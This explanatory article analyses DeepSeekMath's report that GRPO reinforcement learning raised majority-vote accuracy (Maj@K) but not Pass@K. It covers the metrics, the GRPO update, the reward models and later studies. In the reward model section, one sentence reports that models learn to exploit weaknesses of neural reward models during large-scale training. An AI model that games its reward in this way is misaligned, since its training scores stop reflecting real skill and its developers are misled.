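# DeepSeekMath's finding that reinforcement learning raised Maj@K but not Pass@K

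## What do Maj@K and Pass@K measure, and how can one rise without the other?

Maj@K is how often a majority vote over K attempts gives the right answer, and Pass@K is how often at least one of the K attempts is right. Reinforcement learning raised Maj@K but not Pass@K for DeepSeekMath 7B, a mathematics language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *DeepSeekMath* that the training had made the model's output distribution more robust, and that the gain did not seem to come from better fundamental capabilities.

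### Why one model gives many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Two runs on the same question can therefore diverge at any step and end in different answers. The probability that the model answers 7 is the sum of the probabilities of all the solutions that end in "7". Maj@K and Pass@K depend only on such answer probabilities.

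*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) defines two common settings that change how a model samples tokens. The first, temperature (t), divides the model's raw token scores before they are converted into probabilities. A value below 1 favours the likelier tokens. At t = 0.7, the temperature in the DeepSeekMath comparison, a 60/40 choice between two tokens becomes about 64/36. As t approaches 0, the program always takes the likeliest token, which researchers call greedy decoding. The second setting, nucleus sampling or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, such as 95%, and drops the rest. Lower temperatures give better text but less variety. The chance of a correct answer therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, so a comparison of two models has to hold those settings fixed.

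DeepSeekMath 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, comes in three versions. Pre-training on a large body of text produced the Base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, turned Base into the Instruct model. Reinforcement learning then turned Instruct into the RL model, and the finding concerns this last step. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm (here GRPO) makes high-scoring solutions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual goal as the average reward of a single sampled response. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, that average is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so the goal doesn't directly measure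 success over 64 attempts.

Shao and colleagues ran their comparison on two sets of questions. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of them, GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,000 of them for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6.

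*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 school competition problems, 5,000 of them for testing, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones (the answer is 7). On a sample of 20 problems, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right, and a university student who does not like mathematics got 8. Questions in both sets have a short final answer, so a program can check each attempt and count how many attempts agree.

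### Pass@K

Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of K sampled answers is correct. It comes from code generation, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues took the measure from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and gave it the form now generally used in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Brown, Juravsky and colleagues call the same quantity coverage in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024).

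Suppose a model answers a given question correctly with probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so for that question

Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

The score on a benchmark is the average of this over its questions.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate it from samples. Drawing just K answers and noting whether any is correct gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

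1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that K answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 100 samples, one of them correct, a random 64 will include the correct one 64% of the time, so the estimate of Pass@64 is 64%. Putting the observed rate of 1% straight into the first formula would give 47%. That shortcut is biased: the curve 1 − (1 − p)^K bends downwards in p, so errors in the estimated rate pull the result down on average. The estimator with the binomial coefficients has no such bias, though on a single question it can still land far from the truth.

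Pass@K can overstate how well a model performs in use. Chen and colleagues compare it to letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of the K samples. A user with 64 different answers to a mathematics problem and no way to check them gains little from one of them being right. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead use Pass@K to find out which problems a model could potentially solve. They prefer it to voting for this purpose because a vote can discard a correct answer that the model produced.

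Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) object to that use in *Beyond Pass@k*, arguing that at large K, Pass@K mixes real ability with luck. For any p above zero, however small, Pass@K approaches 100% as K grows. One of their test sets, made of probability problems, has only 30 distinct answers, and their starting model reached 100% on it with 8,192 samples per question. Even at K = 64, blind guessing among 30 equally likely values would give a Pass@K of about 89%. Answers in MATH are more varied, so guessing is less of a worry there, but a model can still reach a correct final number through a faulty argument.

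### Maj@K

Maj@K is the share of questions a model answers correctly when one samples K answers and takes the most frequent. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named this method self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model write out its reasoning many times and counted only the final answers. They suspected that correct lines of reasoning, however different, agree on the result more often than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. DeepSeekMath's RL model scored 51.7% on MATH with one answer per question and 60.9% with a vote over 64.

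The winning answer needs only the most votes, not more than half of them, despite the name. (Dragoi and colleagues treat Maj@K as requiring over 50%, which is a different measure.) Ties for first place are usually broken at random.

As K grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model produces it. Maj@K on a question therefore tends to 1 if the correct answer is the most probable, and to 0 if a wrong answer is more probable. If the correct answer and one wrong answer are exactly tied for most probable, Maj@K tends to one half, as a proof in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that voting accuracy over a whole benchmark converges exponentially fast to the share of questions whose correct answer is the model's most probable one.

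This is why Maj@K stops improving long before Pass@K does. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on the Minerva models, reports that majority voting reached 97% of its large-K accuracy by K = 64 on MATH and by K = 16 on GSM8K, while Pass@K kept rising. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that any nonzero probability on the correct answer helps a model produce it at least once, whereas a vote succeeds only if the correct answer is sampled more often than any other answer.

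### How the two come apart

At K = 1, Maj@K and Pass@K both equal p, because a vote over one answer returns that answer. Their average over a benchmark is ordinary single-sample accuracy, so Pass@1 rises whenever that accuracy does. Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeekMath's accuracy with one answer per question from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. Unless sampling at temperature 0.7 gave very different results, Pass@1 also rose by about five points on each benchmark, and the claim that reinforcement learning did not raise Pass@K can hold only for larger K.

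At K = 64, Maj@K can rise sharply while Pass@K barely changes. For example, the correct answer to a question might have a probability of 30% before training, while one popular wrong answer has 40% and many other wrong answers share the rest. Training then raises the correct answer to 50% and lowers the popular wrong one to 25%. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives the exact formula for calculating the chance of each possible vote count from these probabilities. The correct answer wins a vote of 64 attempts about 17% of the time before training and about 99% of the time after it. Pass@64 has almost no room to rise, because the chance that all 64 attempts miss was already about one in eight billion before training.

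On a hard question, training might raise the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 2% while a wrong answer stays at 20%. The majority vote would be wrong both before and after training, but Pass@64 would rise from 47% to 73%.

| Question | Correct on one attempt | Pass@8 | Pass@64 | Maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, before training | 30% | 94% | about 100% | about 17% |
| Easier, after training | 50% | 99.6% | about 100% | about 99% |
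| Hard, before training | 1% | 8% | 47% | about 0% |
| Hard, after training | 2% | 15% | 73% | about 0% |

An unchanged Pass@64 is therefore compatible with a large improvement on questions that the model already answers correctly in more than about 7% of attempts. Pass@64 is already above 99% on such questions, so the model could become completely reliable on all of them while its Pass@64 on them rose by less than a percentage point. An unchanged Pass@64 is, however, evidence against a general rise in success on questions that the model previously got right once in a hundred attempts, or never.

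Dragoi and colleagues express this dependence on hard questions exactly. For each success rate τ, let G(τ) be the share of questions that the model answers correctly at least that often. Pass@K is a weighted average of G(τ) over τ from 0 to 1, with weight K(1 − τ)^(K − 1). At K = 1 the weight is the same everywhere, so Pass@1 is single-sample accuracy. At K = 64 about 96% of the weight falls on success rates below 5%.

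Since a benchmark score is an average, a flat Pass@64 can also conceal gains on some hard questions that losses on others cancel out. And the losses can be the larger. Suppose a benchmark consists of the easier question above, improving from 30% to 50%, and a hard one that slips from 2% to 1%. Average single-sample accuracy rises from 16% to 25.5%, and average Pass@64 falls from 86% to 74%. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, sorts questions with this possibility in mind, by how often the model succeeds before reinforcement learning:

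- easy questions, with a single-sample success rate above 60%;
- reachable ones, between 10% and 60%;
- boundary ones, below 10% but with a better than 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, which works out at a rate above roughly 0.2%;
- questions out of reach, where even 256 attempts give a 40% chance or less.

Zhou acknowledges that the cut-offs are a matter of convenience, but they single out the boundary questions, which add almost nothing to single-sample accuracy and a great deal to Pass@K at large K. A model can therefore stop solving many of these questions while its single-sample accuracy rises.

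The measures can also separate in this way without reinforcement learning. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K solutions for 100 passes through the data. Accuracy with a single guess rose almost throughout, but the share of problems solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. They attributed the fall to the model becoming overconfident and covering fewer of the possible solutions. The next stage of their work needed varied solutions, so for that they fine-tuned the model for only two passes, stopping well before single-guess accuracy peaked.

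## How was the 7B model trained with GRPO?

DeepSeekMath 7B began as a programming model, DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5 7B. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) describes how DeepSeek made that model by training its general 7B language model on two trillion more tokens, 70% of them source code.

Shao and colleagues trained this model on another 500 billion tokens to make the Base model. Of those tokens, 56% came from mathematical web pages and 20% from GitHub code. The rest came from scientific papers, mathematical code, and ordinary English and Chinese text. The web pages held only 120 billion tokens, so training went through them a little more than twice. To keep test questions out, the researchers removed any passage that shared a run of ten words with GSM8K, MATH or several other benchmarks.

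Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the Instruct model used 776,000 English and Chinese problems, with solutions written in words, as programs, or as a mix of the two. It ran for 500 steps, each with 256 sequences of up to about 4,000 tokens.

### The GRPO update

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) in the same paper, as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. "Policy" is the field's word for the model in training. One round of GRPO goes as follows:

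1. The current model writes a group of G answers to each question in a batch.
2. A reward function gives each answer a score.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which is positive if the answer beat the group average.
4. The program adjusts the model so that the tokens of answers with positive advantages become more probable and those of answers with negative advantages less probable. A clip limits the change, and a KL penalty discourages drift away from a reference model.

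When each answer gets a single score, the update maximises the average, over questions and groups, of

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ] − β Dᵢₜ }

where

- oᵢ is the i-th answer in the group, |oᵢ| is its length in tokens, and t runs over those tokens;
- ρᵢₜ is the probability the model now gives to token t of answer i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer;
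- Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r) is the advantage, with rᵢ the answer's score and r all the scores in the group;
- clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is ρᵢₜ, cut off at the ends of that range;
- Dᵢₜ = u − log u − 1 is the KL penalty, where u is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's;
- β, the KL coefficient, sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose ε is 0.2. Once a token in a good answer has become 20% more probable than it was at sampling, the objective offers nothing for raising it further in that round. For a bad answer the limit is a 20% fall. This only matters if the program makes several updates from one set of answers. The DeepSeekMath run made one update per round, so ρ was exactly 1 at that update and the clip had no effect. What remains, in the simplified form that Shao and colleagues derive, is a push on each token of size

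Aᵢ + β(u − 1).

The reference model is usually the one from which reinforcement learning starts, here Instruct. With β at 0.04, a token whose probability has doubled since the start of training has u = 1/2, and the penalty subtracts 0.02 from the weight on its gradient. The penalty can subtract at most 0.04, while advantages are typically around 1 in size, so it only weakly restrains any single token, although it keeps acting in every round.

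PPO normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. Shao and colleagues instead put it directly into the objective to keep the advantages simple. They call the formula for D an unbiased estimator, which is correct for the value of the KL divergence. However, *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out that differentiating D, when it is used in this way, gives a biased estimate of the KL divergence's gradient.

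### What GRPO drops from PPO

PPO computes advantages using a second network, the value model, which predicts how much reward will follow from any point in an unfinished answer. This network is typically about as large as the policy, so it substantially increases memory use and computation. It is also hard to train for language models because the reward is usually given only at the last token, while the value model has to be accurate at every token.

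GRPO drops the value model and uses the group's mean score as the baseline. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this leaves two copies of the language model in memory, the policy and the reference, while PPO needs three. However, GRPO usually needs many more samples per question.

The case for GRPO over PPO is mostly that it takes fewer resources. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared the two algorithms on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but came close after careful tuning.

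### A group of four

Take a question with four answers, of which only the first is right, and let the rewards be 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version, which divides by three instead of four, would give +1.5 and −0.5.)

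| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1, 1 | no signal |
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.05 | −0.82, 0, −0.82, +1.63 |

If all four rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from comparing the answers. The standard deviation is also zero, and programs typically skip the question, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes. *DAPO* (2025) also keeps sampling until the batch contains only questions with both right and wrong answers.

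With 0/1 rewards and a success rate of p, a group of G answers gives no signal with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, this probability is 43% with eight answers and about 0.1% with 64. At a success rate of 1%, even groups of 64 give no signal 53% of the time. The model learns nothing from a question it never gets right, however often the question comes up.

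Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with 0/1 rewards the size of a group's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. Without the division, it would be proportional to the square of the standard deviation. A question with one right answer in 64 therefore gets about a quarter of the weight of a question with 32, instead of about a sixteenth. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this extra weight on very hard and very easy questions as a bias and removes it. The extra weight might help Pass@K, though, since hard questions dominate that measure at large K.

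All of this holds for rewards of 0 or 1, but a reward model gives graded scores, so four wrong answers will almost never score exactly the same and the group still produces an update. In the last row of the table, all four answers get very low scores, yet the one with 0.05 gets an advantage of +1.63, nearly as much as the only right answer in the first row. The model learns something from a question it could not solve if that answer was the closest to a correct solution, but if the difference was noise, training has made a wrong answer more likely. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that dividing by the group's standard deviation is harmless for 0/1 rewards but can greatly magnify small differences between graded ones, though it describes this as a worst case, not the typical outcome.

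### The reward model

DeepSeekMath's rewards came from a neural network that Shao and colleagues trained from the Base model. They built its training data using the method from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which needs no human graders. A model writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and a program labels each solution by whether its final answer is correct. A network trained on these labels is called an outcome reward model, and it gives one score to a whole solution.

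*Math-Shepherd* also labels individual steps. A second model writes eight continuations from each step of a solution, and the step counts as good if at least one reaches the correct answer. These labels train a process reward model, which scores every step. Both kinds of label are noisy, since a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning.

DeepSeek used a rule to judge the answers in the reward model's training data, but used the reward model to score answers during reinforcement learning. With a verifiable reward, the rule itself would have given the score. DeepSeek later used rule-based rewards for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*, because it had found that models learn to exploit the weaknesses of neural reward models in large-scale training.

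### Settings of the final run

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Questions | about 144,000, related to GSM8K and MATH |
| Answers sampled per question | 64 |
| Maximum length | 1,024 tokens |
| Batch size | 1,024 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 |
| KL coefficient (β) | 0.04 |
| Updates per sampling round | 1 |

The questions came from the SFT data, so Instruct had already trained on them with worked solutions. GSM8K and MATH together have only about 15,000 training questions, which suggests that most of the 144,000 were variants or repeats. Shao and colleagues left out the other SFT questions to see whether reinforcement learning would also help on benchmarks its training questions did not cover. They later said that the narrow choice of questions, together with simple sampling, might explain why only Maj@K improved.

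It isn't clear whether the batch size counts answers or questions. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a batch of 512 means 32 questions with 16 answers each. If DeepSeekMath's batch size also counts answers, each batch held 16 questions, and one pass through the data would take about 9,000 updates. If it counts questions, a pass would take about 140. Section 4.2 of *DeepSeekMath*, which describes the run, does not give the number of updates.

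That section also doesn't specify whether the rewards were for outcomes or for process. With outcome rewards, every token in an answer has the same advantage. With process rewards, GRPO normalises each step's score against all the step scores in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Training can then make one token in an answer more likely and another less likely.

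DeepSeekMath also doesn't state the number of iterations. In the iterative version of GRPO, the reward model is trained further on the current model's answers, mixed with 10% of older data. The current model then becomes the new reference, and training continues. Shao and colleagues tried two such iterations on the 7B model and report a significant improvement, mostly from the first. If the released RL model had more than one iteration, the KL penalty no longer tied it to Instruct after the first, so it could move further away.

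### Comparisons on a smaller model

Shao and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter Instruct model to help choose between training methods, so these results may not carry over fully to the 7B model. The simplest method, rejection sampling fine-tuning, samples answers, throws away the wrong ones and fine-tunes on the rest. The offline version samples all the answers from the original SFT model, while the online version samples them from the current model. The two did about equally well early in training, when the current model still resembled the original, but online sampling was clearly better later.

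GRPO in turn beat online rejection sampling. In the group of four above, rejection sampling would reinforce the right answer with weight 1 and ignore the other three, whereas GRPO also makes the wrong answers less likely. Shao and colleagues attribute GRPO's better results to these differences in weight. But rejection sampling's rewards came from a rule and GRPO's from a reward model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed.

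Process rewards did better than outcome rewards in the same experiments, so the final run plausibly used them, but this result doesn't show that it did. Process rewards can also require many more tokens. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), which estimates them by sampling continuations throughout training, 50 updates with process rewards used as many tokens as 584 outcome-only updates would. A trained process reward model avoids most of this sampling because it needs continuations only for its own training data.

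### Accuracy with one answer

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | CMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.2% | 36.2% | 71.7% |
| Instruct | 82.9% | 46.8% | 84.6% |
| RL | 88.2% | 51.7% | 88.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised scores on GSM8K and MATH by about five points each, while SFT had raised them by about 19 and 11 points. The SFT gains are approximate because the Base model had worked examples in its prompt. Reinforcement learning cut the share of wrong answers on GSM8K by almost a third, from 17.1% to 11.8%, and on MATH by about a tenth.

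The gain on CMATH, a set of Chinese elementary school problems, is the most informative of the three. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 88.8%, which memorised answers cannot easily explain because all the reinforcement learning questions were in English. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.6% on a Chinese translation of grade-school problems. The RL model also did better on both Chinese benchmarks when it could write and run programs, although its reinforcement learning used only solutions written in words.

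## What did the comparison show, and how far does it support the authors' conclusion?

To find out why reinforcement learning had helped, Shao and colleagues sampled many answers from the Instruct and RL models at temperature 0.7 and compared their Maj@K and Pass@K on GSM8K and MATH. Reinforcement learning raised Maj@K, which is good evidence that it made the model more consistent. It did not raise Pass@K, but that is much weaker evidence that the training added no capability.

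### The curves

The paper shows the results as curves, without a table of values or margins of error. The only voting score in the text is the RL model's 60.9% on MATH with 64 answers. The text has no matching score for Instruct, so readers can't tell from it how much reinforcement learning contributed to the 60.9%.

The RL model leads on Pass@K by probably about five points at K = 1, but the curves intersect at a small K, and from there on it has no advantage. Yue and colleagues describe the trend as similar to their own results, in which the starting model catches up with the trained one as K grows and then overtakes it.

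The missing margins of error are a fairly small problem. If the curves cover all 5,000 MATH test questions and Pass@K is around 85%, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/5,000), or about half a percentage point. A five-point lead at large K would therefore have been easy to see. But chance could still produce a gap of about one point in either direction, so it is hard to tell whether the curves merge or narrowly cross.

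### The authors' conclusion

Shao and colleagues stated one half of their conclusion more confidently than the other. They wrote that the findings "indicate" a more robust output distribution, but only that "it seems" the improvement came from "boosting the correct response from TopK rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". The second claim means that Instruct could already produce the correct answer within K attempts, and that reinforcement learning made that answer more frequent.

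In support, DeepSeekMath cites an earlier paper, *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), whose first author, Peiyi Wang, was also a core contributor to DeepSeekMath. Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned four of Meta's LLaMA models on worked solutions. They then drew three right and three wrong solutions to each training question and compared the average log-probability per token that the model gave them. The right solution scored higher in only about 70% of pairs on GSM8K and 62% on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

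Wang and colleagues next added an objective that trains the model to score right solutions above wrong ones. Average accuracy on three datasets was 1.9 to 2.6 points higher than with plain SFT, and the advantage grew when they voted over more answers. This fits the claim about robustness well, since SFT leaves too much probability on wrong solutions and correcting that helps voting.

But they didn't measure Pass@K, so we can't tell from their results whether capability changed. One of their experiments shows that better ranking does not guarantee better answers. They trained a 7B model without the constraint that normally stops the scores of poorer solutions from falling too far. It ranked 89% of pairs correctly, compared with 69% after plain SFT, but its accuracy on GSM8K was 7%, compared with 21% after plain SFT.

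The claim about capability therefore depends on the flat Pass@K curves. To get from those curves to a general statement about reinforcement learning, one has to accept three premises:

- Pass@K, at the values of K tested, measures capability.
- If average Pass@K does not rise, the model has not learned to solve new questions.
- What happened in this run would happen with reinforcement learning in general. (The authors' claim about their own model doesn't need this premise, but any wider claim does.)

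### Does Pass@K measure capability?

Later sampling from the released models suggests that a model that fails a MATH question 64 times is rarely unable to solve it. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several DeepSeekMath models at several temperatures on MATH500, a subset of 500 MATH test questions. Their plot goes up to 1,024 attempts per question. With enough attempts, the models found a correct answer to more than 99% of the questions. That figure is for the models as a group. For the RL model alone, they report 90% with over 100 attempts.

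If the RL model is among those that passed 99%, it can correctly answer most of the questions it gets wrong in all 64 attempts, but it rarely does. With a 0.3% success rate on a question, for example, a model has about a 17% chance of answering correctly at least once in 64 attempts and about a 95% chance in 1,024. A flat Pass@64 on MATH would then mean that training did not make rare successes more common on average, which is a narrower limitation than a lack of new capability.

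The same numbers show that the gain in robustness was incomplete. The RL model scored 60.9% on MATH by voting, but at least one of its hundred or so attempts was correct on 90% of the MATH500 questions. The comparison is rough because the test sets and the numbers of attempts differ. Still, on roughly three questions in ten, the RL model seems to have produced a correct answer that then lost the vote.

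Using a larger K on these benchmarks would not show whether reinforcement learning lets models solve new problems, because almost every question is solvable with that many attempts. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out in *MATH-Beyond* that existing base models already solve nearly all of MATH500 with 1,024 attempts. They take this as a sign that current reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what models can already do. It also means that MATH500 has few unsolved questions left that could reveal new abilities. In one experiment by Yue and colleagues, GRPO raised a model's single-sample accuracy on MATH500 from 34.5% to 74.4%, while Pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2%.

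GSM8K has the same problem at much smaller K. Instruct already answered 82.9% of its questions correctly with one attempt, so extra attempts alone would have closed most of the gap to 100%. The MATH result at K = 64 is more informative because the RL model probably still missed at least a tenth of the questions there.

Correct answers can also come from bad reasoning, which Tong and colleagues did not check for. If reinforcement learning replaced lucky answers with sound solutions, Pass@K would not show the improvement. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for other models. They looked at GSM8K questions that a model got right at least once, but in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the starting model's 25 such questions and 23 of the trained model's 25. Luck therefore probably explains little of the Pass@K scores on GSM8K. The share of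 invalid solutions was somewhat larger on harder competition problems, but they checked only about half a dozen of those questions per model.

Sampling both models at a temperature of 0.7 may also put the trained model at a disadvantage at large K. If training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, its samples at that temperature are less varied than the starting model's. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its output was about as varied as the starting model's, its Pass@K improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. The difference in variety is therefore probably not the main explanation, although nobody can rule it out for DeepSeekMath from curves at a single temperature.

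There is also a disagreement about what the word "capability" should cover. Suppose training raises the chance of getting each step of a solution right from 80% to 95%, and that steps fail independently and the model never corrects a mistake. The effect on Pass@64 depends on the length of the problem:

| Steps in the problem | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Pass@64, before | Pass@64, after |
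|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 8 | 17% | 66% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 21% | 8% | about 100% |

GSM8K problems take at most eight steps, so the improvement would look like pure consistency there, even though it would look like a new ability on the 30-step problem. A flat Pass@K curve on short problems therefore can't rule out a large gain on longer ones.

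However, this argument has a weakness in DeepSeekMath's case. MATH contains many questions that the model rarely solved, and if each step had generally become more reliable, Pass@64 should have risen on those questions. Pass@64 did not rise on average. The authors' reading is therefore more plausible for MATH than the ceiling on GSM8K alone would suggest.

### Can a flat average hide newly solved questions?

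An average also stays flat when a model gains some questions and loses as many others. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues found such a pattern in *RLVR vs. Distillation*, where reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the easier questions and lowered it on the hardest. Like Shao and colleagues, they conclude that capability did not improve, but their results show that a flat curve need not mean that little has changed.

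Two lists from Yue and colleagues show how much this can vary. On about 50 consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model missed four of the 23 and solved one that the starting model had missed. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the starting model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

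Shao and colleagues published no such lists for DeepSeekMath, so the number of questions gained and lost is unknown. Even with the lists, some apparent gains could be due to chance. Suppose that 500 of the MATH test questions each have a success rate of 1%. If someone drew two sets of 64 answers to each question from the same model, about 125 questions would have no correct answer in the first set and at least one in the second, so they would look newly solved. About another 125 would look lost. Telling real gains from chance would take many more attempts at each of these questions, from both models.

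The curves indicate that, at the larger values of K, the RL model did not gain clearly more questions than it lost relative to Instruct. That is enough to support a claim about overall performance, but it does not show that Instruct could already solve every problem the RL model could.

### Would other training have had the same result?

Shao and colleagues measured Pass@K before and after reinforcement learning for one 7B model. Yue and colleagues later criticised the study as "limited to a single instruction-tuned model and two math benchmarks". The training questions came from the same two benchmarks. Shao and colleagues gave no Pass@K curves for any other benchmark, such as CMATH.

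The comparison starts from Instruct, so it can't show whether the RL model solves more questions than Base. SFT may have widened the range of questions the model could solve, because it trained the model on worked solutions, or narrowed it, as happened when Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model for too long on GSM8K. In either case, reinforcement learning could have left Pass@K unchanged after SFT.

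The authors suspected that reinforcement learning raised only Maj@K partly because they used only questions from the SFT stage and sampled answers with "a naive nucleus sampling". They didn't explain the mechanism, but each choice could plausibly have had this effect.

If a model already solves most of its training questions occasionally, reinforcement learning mainly teaches it to solve them more often. The RL model's training questions seem to have been largely of this kind. Tong and colleagues used that model to generate solutions to the original GSM8K and MATH training questions. For more than 90% of the questions, it produced 40 correct answers within 2,048 attempts, a success rate of at least about 2%. However, they sampled the model after reinforcement learning, so Instruct's success rates may have been lower.

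Nucleus sampling drops unlikely tokens, which limits which solutions the model can find. If the only route to a solution starts with a dropped token, the model never writes that solution during training, so the reward cannot strengthen it. Shao and colleagues planned to try questions unlike those in the SFT data, together with sampling methods based on tree search, which explores several continuations of a partial solution. They also expected faster text generation to help by letting a model explore more solutions with the same compute.

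Shao and colleagues also warned that the reward model must judge unfamiliar questions and unusual solutions correctly, or reinforcement learning "may merely stabilize the distribution" without improving fundamental capabilities. If the reward model gave a low score to a correct but unusual solution, training would make the language model less likely to produce it. They added that existing algorithms rely fully on the reward, although about 20% of the labels are incorrect even in PRM800K, a dataset in which trained people carefully labelled the steps of solutions. They wanted algorithms that could tolerate such errors.

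Shao and colleagues did not test these explanations by repeating the comparison with different questions, sampling or rewards. If the explanations are right, the flat Pass@K reflects a limit of one training recipe, and Pass@K might rise under a better one.

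## How was the finding first cited, and what did later tests find?

Later tests in mathematics mostly support Shao and colleagues' finding that the advantage from reinforcement learning shrinks as K grows, and in some the starting model ends up ahead. In programming and formal proof, researchers have measured gains that last to K = 128. People citing the finding also broadened it from a result about one fine-tuned model to a claim about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in general.

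### A parallel result from March 2024

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, measured the same quantities on GSM8K a month after *DeepSeekMath* appeared. They don't cite it, so theirs seems to be an independent result. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 models on worked solutions and then compared several kinds of further training:

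- PPO with a sparse reward, which gives 1 for a correct final answer and nothing for the steps before it.
- PPO with a dense reward, which also rewards steps that match a reference solution.
- Expert iteration, which samples 96 answers to each training question, keeps the distinct correct ones and fine-tunes the original model on them. They ran two rounds, after which accuracy stopped improving.

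| Training of the 7B model | One answer | Maj@96 | Pass@96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, four passes through the data | 41% | 47% | 72% |
| The same, then sparse PPO | 44% | 49% | 77% |
| The same, then dense PPO | 43% | 47% | 71% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 55% | 80% |
| SFT, two passes | 36% | 45% | 76% |
| The same, then sparse PPO | 43% | 48% | 80% |

Havrilla and colleagues found that sparse PPO raised Pass@96 by five points and expert iteration raised it by eight. This seems to contradict DeepSeekMath, but they attributed most of the gain to too much SFT. After only two passes of SFT, Pass@96 was already 76%, and the model found an average of 3.7 distinct correct solutions per training question, compared with 2.9 after four passes. They concluded that reinforcement learning improves Pass@96 little beyond what light SFT can achieve.

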